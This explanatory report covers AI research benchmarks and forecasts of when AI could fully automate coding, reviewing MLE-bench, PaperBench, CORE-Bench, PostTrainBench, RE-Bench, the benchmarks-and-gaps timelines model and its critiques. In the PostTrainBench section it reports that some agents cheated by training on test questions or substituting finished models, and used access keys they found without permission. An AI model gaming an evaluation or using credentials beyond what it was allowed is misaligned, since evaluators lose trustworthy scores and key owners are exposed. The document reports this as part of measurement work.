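MLE-bench compares agents with far more people than RE-Bench does. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the model that makes the best predictions from a set of data. An agent gets the description and data, has 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU), and submits predictions for test data it has not seen. The benchmark awards medals based on where the result would have placed on the competition's final leaderboard. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% if the competition had at least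 1,000 teams, but only the top 40% if it had fewer than 250.

The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. In the original tests, the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview using AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle. It won medals in 16.9% of attempts. One year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported a score of 43.56% across all 75 competitions, including gold medals in 22.67%.

*EurekAgent* (June 2026) reports a higher figure on a much smaller test, with medals in six of seven competitions (85.71%). The developers chose the seven from the 22 competitions that the MLE-bench team had rated least complex, and ran their agent once on each. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends from about 49% to 97%. That interval doesn't account for the selection of easier competitions, so the result doesn't establish how the agent would do on the full benchmark.

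MLE-bench also provides some of the best evidence on repeated attempts. o1-preview earned a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt, and in 34.1% when any of eight attempts could count. If every attempt at every competition had an independent 16.9% chance, eight attempts would succeed 77% of the time. The actual gain was much smaller because the agent repeatedly failed at many of the same competitions. Since eight times as much agent labor won only about twice as many medals, counting eight copies of an agent as eight times the labor in a forecast would overstate their contribution.

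Allowing repeated attempts can hide large differences between models. The older GPT-4o scored as well with six attempts as o1-preview did with one. Extending GPT-4o's time limit from 24 to 100 hours helped less, raising its score from 8.7% to 11.8%. Adding a second GPU made no clear difference, and the researchers found no sign in the logs they read that the agent had tried to use it.

The human comparison is demanding, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. It is also uneven. Human teams often work for weeks or months while agents have a day, but agents can use methods invented after the older competitions and may have seen winning solutions in their training data. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues tested for the effect of prior exposure by rewriting the descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognize, and GPT-4o's score barely changed, from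 8.5% to 8.4%. They warned that this result might not hold for future models.

Leaderboards record each team's rank but not its working hours, so a medal can't be converted into hours of human work. The researchers did estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution to each competition, excluding the time spent training models: under two hours for 22 competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten for 15. However, a sensible solution may fall well short of a medal.

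### Replicating papers from scratch

PaperBench, from OpenAI, is closer to research than a Kaggle competition, where competitors know exactly what they have to optimize. In PaperBench, an agent has to work out from a published paper which experiments to run and how. Starace and colleagues chose 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications, and has to write software that reproduces the results without looking at the original code.

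Each paper has a grading rubric that one of its authors helped write. The rubrics divide the 20 papers into 8,316 small requirements of three kinds: the code appears to implement something correctly, a particular experiment ran, or the output matches a result in the paper. An AI judge marks each requirement as met or not, and the score is the weighted share that the agent met. A score of 21% therefore means partial progress on many papers, not a complete replication of one paper in five.

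The judge makes the test affordable, at about $66 per submission instead of tens of hours of an expert's time. Its decisions agree fairly well with those of human graders, with an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 combines the share of positive decisions that are right with the share of true positives found, and 1 is perfect.)

In the main experiment, which had a limit of 12 hours per paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, partly because it often stopped early. Using a scaffold that prevented it from stopping and prompted it to work step by step raised its score to 24.4%, and extending the limit to 36 hours raised it to 26.0%. These early-2025 models were much weaker than today's, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can replicate now.

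When the judge graded only whether the code looked right, without running it, o1 scored 43.4%, but much of its apparently correct code did not lead to a working replication. Scores on this easier test had a correlation of only 0.48 with scores on the full test, so they would be a poor substitute for full scores in a forecast.

For the human comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning. Three of them attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three continued. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

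The researchers also graded the work at several points, which allows a rough estimate of how much expert labor o1's output was equivalent to. On the four papers, o1 improved little after the first hour, and the human experts overtook it after about 24 hours, so its output was equivalent to up to about a day of expert work. The true figure could be smaller, because the 24 hours include time when experiments ran unattended, or larger, because the comparison uses the best of three experts and a typical one would have taken longer.

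Up to a certain quality of replication, o1 worked 24 times as fast as an expert, but beyond that point more hours of its work added almost nothing. Multiplying o1's labor by 24 in a takeoff model would wrongly imply that o1 could finish the project at the same pace.

### Reproducing results from supplied code

CORE-Bench is much easier than PaperBench because the agent receives the original code and data. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences, with three levels of difficulty for each paper. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a trained model was. The agent passes only if it answers every question about the paper correctly.

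Siegel and colleagues reproduced each paper's results by hand three times to establish the right answers, but these runs are not a timed comparison with experts. They chose papers whose code was known to work, finished in under 45 minutes and needed only a fairly simple command to run. The best agent in the original tests passed 21% of the hardest tasks.

By 2026, agents had saturated the benchmark. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected it after finding errors in 15 of the old tasks, and shortcuts in 20 that let an agent find an answer without reproducing the result. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all 39 tasks in the corrected version, and several other agents passed 38.

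The rise to 100% overstates how much the models improved. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 passed 26.7% of the hardest tasks using CORE-Agent, the scaffold that came with the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold on the corrected tasks, and it passed 84.6%. The model was the same, so the difference came from better scaffolding, corrected tasks or both. They also ran GPT-5.4 on the corrected tasks with each scaffold, which isolates the scaffold's effect. The model passed 51.3% with CORE-Agent and 94.9% with Codex. A forecaster who plotted each year's best score against model release dates would attribute all of these gains to the models.

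Nadgir and colleagues then measured how much time an agent saves on similar work. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers outside the benchmark, in 50 sessions randomly assigned to be done by hand or with an agent. The manual sessions took 2.11 times as long as the agent sessions. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the agent sessions did. But the five researchers were testing the agent for their own study, and nobody checked whether the reproduced results were correct.

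In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work once a person had started it. The speedup of 2.11 therefore measures how much faster the work was finished. The saving in human labor could have been much greater if people did something else while they waited. By Amdahl's law, if a researcher spends a tenth of the week on this kind of work, finishing it 2.11 times as fast would speed up the whole week's work by only about 6%.

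### Training a language model

The tasks most relevant to a takeoff model are those in which AI improves other AI. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests one important part of this, called post-training. Companies use post-training to turn a base model, which has been trained to predict text, into an assistant that follows instructions and solves problems. In the benchmark, an agent receives a small base model and has ten hours on one powerful GPU to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agent has internet access but gets no training data or starter code, so it has to choose the method and find the data itself.

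The benchmark pairs four base models with seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, software tool use, writing and health advice. The score is a weighted average of the trained models' results. Base models average 7.5%, and the versions their developers post-trained average 51.1%. In March 2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%.

Base models often fail because they don't answer in the required format, and part of that improvement came from teaching them to do so. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the average rose to 18.1%. The best agent's ten hours of post-training raised the average only about five points more than the worked examples did.

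Agents have since improved substantially. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports scores of 36.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 39.02% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in a specialized scaffold. The best agent had closed 36% of the gap between the base models' score and that of the developers' versions in March, and 72% by November. Some of this improvement comes from the specialized scaffold, since GLM-5.2 scored 31.70% in a general-purpose one. The specialized scaffold gives the agent a library of more than 300 papers on the kinds of skills the seven tests measure, so its advantage might be smaller on an unfamiliar problem.

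The gap compares agents with human engineers only indirectly. The developers had the advantage of expert teams and thousands of GPU hours, but they were building general-purpose assistants, while each agent had to improve a model on only one test. On tool use, this narrow focus let an agent raise one of Google's small models to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. On competition mathematics, the November scaffold averaged only 11%, against 29% for the developers' versions. There is also no record of how many hours the human teams spent on any of these skills, so closing 72% of the gap can't be converted into a share of their work.

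Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model its developers had already post-trained. Others found access keys and used them without permission to generate training data. An AI judge checks for contaminated data and substituted models, and gives any run it flags the base model's score. This penalty lowers the average scores of agents that cheat, but any cheating the judge misses raises them.

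### Which scores convert into labor

| Suite | What the score means | Human comparison | Early best score | Later high score | Labor-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Quality of solution; METR also uses pass or fail | Experts working up to 8 hours | About 0.6 (early 2025) | 97% pass rate (2026) | Yes, up to about 8 hours |
| MLE-bench | Share of attempts that win a medal | Kaggle leaderboards, without working hours | 16.9% (2024) | 43.56% on all tasks (2025) | No |
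| PaperBench | Weighted share of rubric requirements met | PhD-level experts on four papers, up to 48 hours | 21.0% (2025) | 26.0% with a 36-hour limit (2025) | Roughly, for those papers |
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | Share of papers with every answer right | No timed baseline | 21% (2024) | 100% on the corrected version (2026) | No |
| PostTrainBench | Weighted average of trained models' test scores | Developers' own models, without working hours | 23.2% (March 2026) | 39.02% (November 2026) | No |

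Only RE-Bench and PaperBench have both the graded score and the human results after different amounts of work that the conversion requires. The other three benchmarks give success rates or scores relative to a standard. Forecasters can use those to estimate when AI will be able to do a certain kind of task, but not to put a quantity of labor into a production function. Researchers could add human working hours to these benchmarks by paying experts to do the tasks, as METR did.

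The five benchmarks leave out the kinds of research that are hardest to score. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work up to June 2026 and found AI strongest on structured tasks whose results can be checked externally, and much less reliable at original ideas and scientific judgment. None of the benchmarks requires an agent to decide which question is worth investigating, so a labor-equivalent derived from any of them covers only engineering work. A forecaster who adds it to a company's whole research staff assumes that the agent is as good at judgment as it is at coding.

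The conversion is also becoming more expensive as agents improve. An eight-hour baseline was long enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not for Claude Opus 4.6. To measure how much labor a current agent replaces, researchers would have to give experts tasks that take weeks and record their progress often enough to find when they reached the agent's score.

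## Forecasters' estimates of the distance from RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

Forecasters can use RE-Bench scores to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive, rather than converting them into hours of labor. A superhuman coder is an AI that does all the coding in AI research faster and more cheaply than a company's engineers. Lifland and Jurkovic's "benchmarks and gaps" method, from April 2025, is still the most explicit translation of a research benchmark into a date. They forecast when AI agents would reach the practical maximum score on RE-Bench, listed what those agents would still be unable to do at a real AI company, and estimated how many months of progress each missing ability would take. They then added those months to the forecast date for reaching that score to get a date for the superhuman coder.

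The forecasters also ran a simpler model that extends the trend in time horizon. Lifland gave the benchmarks-and-gaps model significantly more weight because it makes the differences between a benchmark and a job explicit, so others can dispute each one.

### Dating the start of the countdown

Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation of RE-Bench as an average score of 1.5 on five of its seven tasks, at a cost per task no higher than a human expert's wages. They estimated that the best human would score 1.5. The record at the time was roughly 0.6.

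To estimate when agents would reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, the forecasters fitted a logistic curve to the record score over time. This S-shaped curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off below a ceiling. Benchmark scores often follow this shape, but the early part of the curve contains very little information about where the ceiling is, and in early 2025 RE-Bench scores had not clearly begun to level off. The forecasters therefore chose the ceiling themselves, drawing it from a bell curve centered on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The fitted curve reached 1.5 some time in 2026, and changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved that date by about half a year.

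A ceiling of 2.0 was fairly high, since METR's estimates for the seven individual tasks averaged 1.67. With a lower ceiling, the curve flattens sooner and reaches 1.5 later, or never reaches it if the ceiling is below 1.5.

The simulation used each forecaster's own 80% interval rather than the fitted date itself. Jurkovic's interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and the forecasting company FutureSearch used September 2025 to January 2031. They all saw the same fitted curve, so the difference of about four years between the ends of the intervals comes from judgment.

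### Seven gaps

An agent that saturates RE-Bench can do tasks that take a person about a working day, involve changing around 250 lines of code, and come with a scoring function. Lifland and Jurkovic described seven ways in which coding at a company is harder than this. They turned these into milestones, each of which keeps the earlier difficulties and adds another, so AI has to pass them in order. Forecasters estimated the distance in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace, which includes that year's growth in computing power.

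| Gap | What AI must newly be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects that take a person about a month, with 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Change over 20,000 lines of code in files totaling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests to check the result | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
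| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknowns | Overcome any difficulty missing from this list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

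The forecasters had reasonable data for only two of these gaps, "time horizon" and "cost and speed". Their medians for those two add up to 25 months for Lifland, 22 for Jurkovic and 26 for FutureSearch. For the other five gaps, the totals are 18, 11 and 48 months. Almost all of the difference between 33 months and 75 therefore comes from gaps the forecasters had to estimate by intuition.

The estimates for missing feedback rested on little evidence. Lifland guessed that losing the option of best-of-K sampling would set agents back by 1 to 18 months. Because this loss is only part of what makes real work hard to evaluate, he multiplied that range by 2 to 10. He then kept 10% to 50% of the result, because an AI that could complete month-long projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the three ranges, which gave an interval of 0.8 to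 45 months with a median of 6. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the three ranges gives about 4 months.

Jurkovic had some evidence from METR, which sorts its tasks by messiness. On messy tasks shorter than an hour, the best model of February 2025 succeeded about 60% of the time, a rate that models had passed on cleaner tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was 7 months. His median of 3 months is shorter than both lags. He expected AI that could manage very long projects to have closed about half of the gap already, and thought that training on easily checked tasks might also improve performance on other tasks.

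### Why the medians do not simply add up

The bottom row of the table shows how long the work would take if every gap had its median length. The median of the total is longer, because each gap has a long tail of possible delays. Lifland's 80% interval for the time-horizon gap, for example, runs from 2 to 144 months.

Suppose two gaps can each take 2, 6 or 18 months, with equal probability. Their medians add up to 12 months. If the gaps are independent, the median of the nine equally likely totals is 20 months, because an 18-month gap is further above the 6-month median than a 2-month gap is below it. If both gaps are always the same length, the total is 4, 12 or 36 months, and the median is 12.

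Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps, because whatever makes one ability hard to achieve probably makes the others hard too. Their totals therefore lie between these two cases. A rough calculation with Lifland's intervals gives a median of about 50 months, compared with 43 from adding the medians.

### The largest gap

Lifland got his 18 months for time horizon by counting doublings, starting from the time horizon of an agent that had just saturated RE-Bench. Its average score would match the best human's over eight hours, but because AI skills are uneven, he guessed that it would match the best human on about 60% of tasks. The milestone requires 80% reliability. METR had found that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts a model's time horizon by a factor of about five, so Lifland supposed that going from 60% to 80% would cut it by a factor of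 about 3.5. Dividing eight hours by 3.5 gives a little over two hours, and he settled on about 2.5 hours.

A working month is 160 hours, which is exactly six doublings from 2.5 hours. At three months per doubling:

log₂(160 ÷ 2.5) × 3 = 6 × 3 = 18 months

This result depends far more on the doubling time than on the benchmark reading. If the agent's time horizon at saturation were 5 hours instead of 2.5, the gap would shrink by one doubling, or three months. The forecasters' 80% interval for the doubling time ran from half a month to 18 months, so six doublings could take anywhere from 3 to 108 months.

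The forecasters started with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run trend and a faster recent one. They lowered it to about 3 months, partly because the trend might have accelerated by the time agents saturated RE-Bench. They also thought that extending METR's trend would overshoot the milestone, because it would imply progress on other difficulties too, such as missing feedback. They combined these considerations by intuition.

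Lifland also gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. Over six doublings, this shortens the gap only from 18 months to 14. The effect is much larger over many more doublings, as in the time-horizon model.

### From months of progress to calendar months

If AI speeds up research, 43 months of progress at the 2024 pace will take less than 43 months. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that by the time agents saturated RE-Bench, algorithmic progress would be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. By the time the superhuman coder arrived, it would be 8.5 times as fast as in 2024 in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 times as fast in Jurkovic's. Between those points, this speed multiplier rises exponentially with the share of the gaps that AI has crossed. AI does not speed up the half of progress that comes from more computing power, so the overall pace relative to 2024 is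 the average of the multiplier and 1.

With Lifland's medians, the multiplier on algorithmic progress starts at about 1.2, reaches 3.2 halfway through and ends at 8.5. The overall pace rises from 1.1 to 2.1 to 4.8, so 43 months of progress takes about 22 calendar months. The middle of his range for RE-Bench saturation was around the end of 2026, which puts the superhuman coder in late 2028. His full simulation gave a median of December 2028. Unlike this calculation, it draws every input at random, subtracts about a month because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones, and halves the growth of computing power from 2029.

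The assumed speedups save about 21 months, more than the time-horizon gap adds. Without them, the same medians would put the superhuman coder in mid-2030. Lifland's 80% interval for the superhuman coder's multiplier ran from 2.5 to 40. In the same calculation, a multiplier of 2.5 gives 31 calendar months and a multiplier of 40 gives 14. So even if RE-Bench had measured the starting point perfectly and every gap had its median length, the date would still be uncertain by about 17 months.

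Jurkovic's simulation gave a median arrival date of 2027 for a superhuman coder, and FutureSearch's gave January 2032. Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch all moved their dates later after considering influences outside the model, such as wars and economic conditions. Lifland's overall median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was November 2033.

### The May 2025 correction

Within about a month, Lifland changed the model in response to comments from a reader, Peter Johnson. His median date for the superhuman coder moved from December 2028 to March 2030, and his 80% interval widened to span February 2026 to 2095.

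The most important change was to how the model treats diminishing returns. The April version applied a multiplier directly to the pace of progress. The May version calculates research effort from labor and computing power, then assumes that each doubling of total effort to date yields the same amount of progress, so each further step takes more work than the one before. This change alone moved the median eight months later. Slower growth in the human research workforce added four months, and slower growth in computing power added two. Raising software's share of current progress from 50% to 55% moved the median three months earlier.

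The forecast moved by 15 months only because Lifland had changed the equations connecting AI assistance to progress. These changes did not involve RE-Bench, new results from any benchmark, or the lengths of the gaps.

### FutureSearch's longer gaps

The most direct disagreement came from forecasters who used the same method. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch endorsed the method's structure and roughly accepted the date for RE-Bench saturation, but expected four of the gaps to take much longer to close.

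For engineering complexity, Lifland treated the amount of code like another time horizon. He judged that the step to larger codebases was equivalent to two doublings, or six months, and halved this because nothing else about the tasks would get harder. FutureSearch thought that a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of work, so a trend based on small programs would not predict it well. AI might need training examples of good changes on that scale, which companies might struggle to generate.

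The forecasters disagreed most about missing feedback, for which FutureSearch's estimate was about 14 months above the average of the other two. Schwarz argued that if a software task takes a person six months, developing an AI that can do it is unlikely to take much less than six months, because researchers need about that long to produce examples or check the AI's work. This limit isn't strict, since a company can work on many examples at once and use AI to help check them, but it does explain why a trend measured on tasks with instant scoring might slow down on long projects. Lifland admitted to a similar worry. Progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected.

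The forecasters disagreed about how fast the price of a given level of AI ability will fall. A 30-fold reduction takes about 10 months if the price falls 50-fold a year, and about 18 months if it falls tenfold a year. FutureSearch expected the slower trend. Lifland pointed to a tenfold price drop in four months on RE-Bench, although he gave it less weight because he considered it unusually fast. FutureSearch also allowed almost 15 months for unknowns, mainly because it expected teams of agents to have trouble dividing up work and communicating.

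### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the timelines models. Lifland and his colleagues answered it in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), rejecting most of the objections but conceding several about RE-Bench.

titotal argued that the RE-Bench step had no point. METR had already measured the time horizons of current models, so the simulation could have started from those. Starting at saturation instead forced the forecasters to guess what the time horizon and its doubling time would be at a future date. Lifland and his colleagues basically agreed, and blamed a shortage of time. They removed RE-Bench from the model they released in December 2025, which uses time horizon with an optional extra gap.

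They defended their choice of a ceiling for the logistic curve on the grounds that METR had estimated the maximum scores, human experts had already achieved some high scores, and combining judgment with a statistical fit seemed reasonable. This is a fair defense of using judgment, but it means the fit provides much less independent evidence for 2026 than a reader might assume from the graph. They also agreed that their report should have been clearer that the simulation used the forecasters' own intervals, and they edited it.

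The most consequential error titotal found was in how the code interpolated the speedup multiplier. It interpolated the multiplier itself, but Lifland had meant to interpolate the amount by which it exceeds 1. With a starting value of 1.1 and a final value of 8.5, the code produced a halfway multiplier of √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06, while the intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The faulty version also produces multipliers below 1 when run backward in time, which would mean AI slowed research in earlier years.

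Correcting the formula moved the time-horizon model's median nine months later. With Lifland's medians for benchmarks and gaps, the correction would lengthen the 22 calendar months to about 26. Combined with Johnson's corrections and a few of the forecasters' own, it moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

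titotal also objected to the whole exercise, arguing that people should not base important decisions on a model without strong theory or a record of fitting past data. Lifland and his colleagues replied that people cannot avoid assumptions about timelines when they choose a career or a policy, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. They added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The gap table supports both sides to some extent. It doesn't justify confidence in any particular year, but without it nobody could have seen that the forecasters disagreed mainly about feedback and unknowns.

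### The objection from Amdahl's law

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman criticized AI 2027's assumption that research would run 25 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher and 2,000 times as fast with superintelligence. He argued that, under Amdahl's law, speedups this large require AI to accelerate practically everything involved in building a model, including cleaning data, designing evaluations and testing for safety. In practice, he wrote, the law often starts to limit improvements at speedups as small as twofold.

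Ryan Greenblatt replied that the milestones already account for this because each one refers to the weakest relevant ability. A superhuman coder has to outperform the engineers at every coding task, including any that would otherwise be a bottleneck. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman accepted that he had misread the milestones and withdrew the objection, but added that he might expect AI to take longer to reach milestones this demanding. His concern then applies to the estimated lengths of the gaps, where Lifland had allowed five and a half months for everything missing from his list.

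Greenblatt's reply covers the period after each milestone but not the months before it. Until the superhuman coder arrives, AI by definition cannot do some coding tasks well enough, and these can delay the others. Yet in the original code, algorithmic progress is about three times as fast by the halfway point, and those early speedups are what bring the date forward. Lifland's intended value of 1.87 is easier to reconcile with Amdahl's law.

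Newman's remaining doubt was about messy tasks whose results can't be checked quickly, which is close to FutureSearch's main objection. Lifland answered that coding projects lasting months are messy too, because their intermediate steps are hard to check. An AI that could complete them would probably have learned to handle vague goals. This argument supports his small estimate for missing feedback, but it also makes the time-horizon gap look harder to cross. If such projects require skills that METR's tidier tasks hardly test, the doubling time measured on those tasks could be too short.

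Newman also suspected the AI 2027 forecasters of the usual optimism about how long complicated projects take. One of them replied that his mistakes had been in the other direction, since over three years he had moved his median date for artificial general intelligence from around 2060 to about 2031.

### What happened to RE-Bench

The first part of the forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people predicted the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 1.1, up from an actual score of about 0.6 a year earlier. The result was 1.13, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had run them on the benchmark in time.

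Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, two of the people behind AI 2027, expected even faster progress. Both placed in the top tenth overall, but RE-Bench was their worst question relative to other participants, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

A logistic curve that rises from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 at the end of 2025 would reach 1.5 around autumn 2026 if its ceiling is 2.0, or in early 2027 if its ceiling is 1.67. The forecast of saturation in 2026 was therefore still plausible at the start of that year.

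The 2026 results that Stanford AIMS Lab compiled don't show whether AI reached an average score of 1.5. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of the time, but the pass mark is only the experts' average, so a model could pass almost every attempt and still average well below 1.5. To settle this, someone would have to publish the underlying scores for the five tasks, from runs that cost no more than a human expert.

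Even a confirmed score of 1.5 would test only the first part of the method. The gaps begin at saturation, and no benchmarks exist for the milestones where they end. Lifland and Jurkovic noted when they published that every relevant existing benchmark would be saturated before AI reached those milestones.

### Grading AI 2027's pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) provides a broader check by comparing the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened. It expresses each result as a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. In February 2026, it put the overall pace at roughly 65%. A later note raised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of data up to July.

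The overall figure depends on how they averaged. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures. The predictions also covered very different things:

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
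| A leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Time horizon advanced at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed. It advanced at 66% of the pace of the curve AI 2027 originally published, but that curve contained a plotting error. An average of such different measures is useful for judging whether the scenario as a whole is behind schedule, but it is much weaker evidence about any one gap between RE-Bench and a superhuman coder.

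AI 2027 depicts the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence as happening over the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. They also expected growth in training compute and the research workforce to slow, and allowing for that moved their dates at the 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own medians for full coding automation were later still, at 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

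The most important grade for the benchmarks-and-gaps model is for how much AI was speeding up software research. That speedup was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Over those months, the best RE-Bench score rose from about 0.6 to 1.13, almost exactly as the survey's forecasters expected.

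## Extrapolating task length to a date for full coding automation

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the list of gaps with a single trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It extends this trend until the tasks are long enough that AI could replace a company's programmers. METR's data show the current length and how fast it has been doubling. Forecasters have to guess what length full automation requires and whether later doublings will be easier than earlier ones, and these guesses affect the date more than METR's measurements do.

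### How METR computes a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do its tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

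probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as METR originally found, k is about 0.86. On that curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and about 35% of 20-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about three minutes or less. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

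METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings of time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a newly hired contractor would need for a task, not the time the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and someone who already knew the project might also finish much sooner than the contractor. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

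### The January 2026 revision

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest.

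| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The trend became steeper because the estimates for old models fell and those for new models rose. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the earliest models. The steeper trend came mainly from the choice of tasks and from random variation between runs. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty. Over ten doublings, the difference between 165 and 131 days adds up to 11 months.

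A separate benchmark provides some evidence that the fast trend is real. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of roughly five months between June 2023 and February 2026, using different tasks and a language model's estimates of how long people would take to do them. This is closer to METR's 131 days for a similar period than to METR's long-run figure.

### How far METR can still measure

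METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimating the task length at which an agent fails half the time requires tasks that the agent often fails, and METR's suite had few of them by then. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

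METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, which matches the upper figure in that forecast.

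Going from 12 hours in February to about 40 in November would be fewer than two doublings in nine months, which is slower than one every 3.6 months. But this comparison is weak evidence of a slowdown, because February's interval was so wide and the tasks have changed so much.

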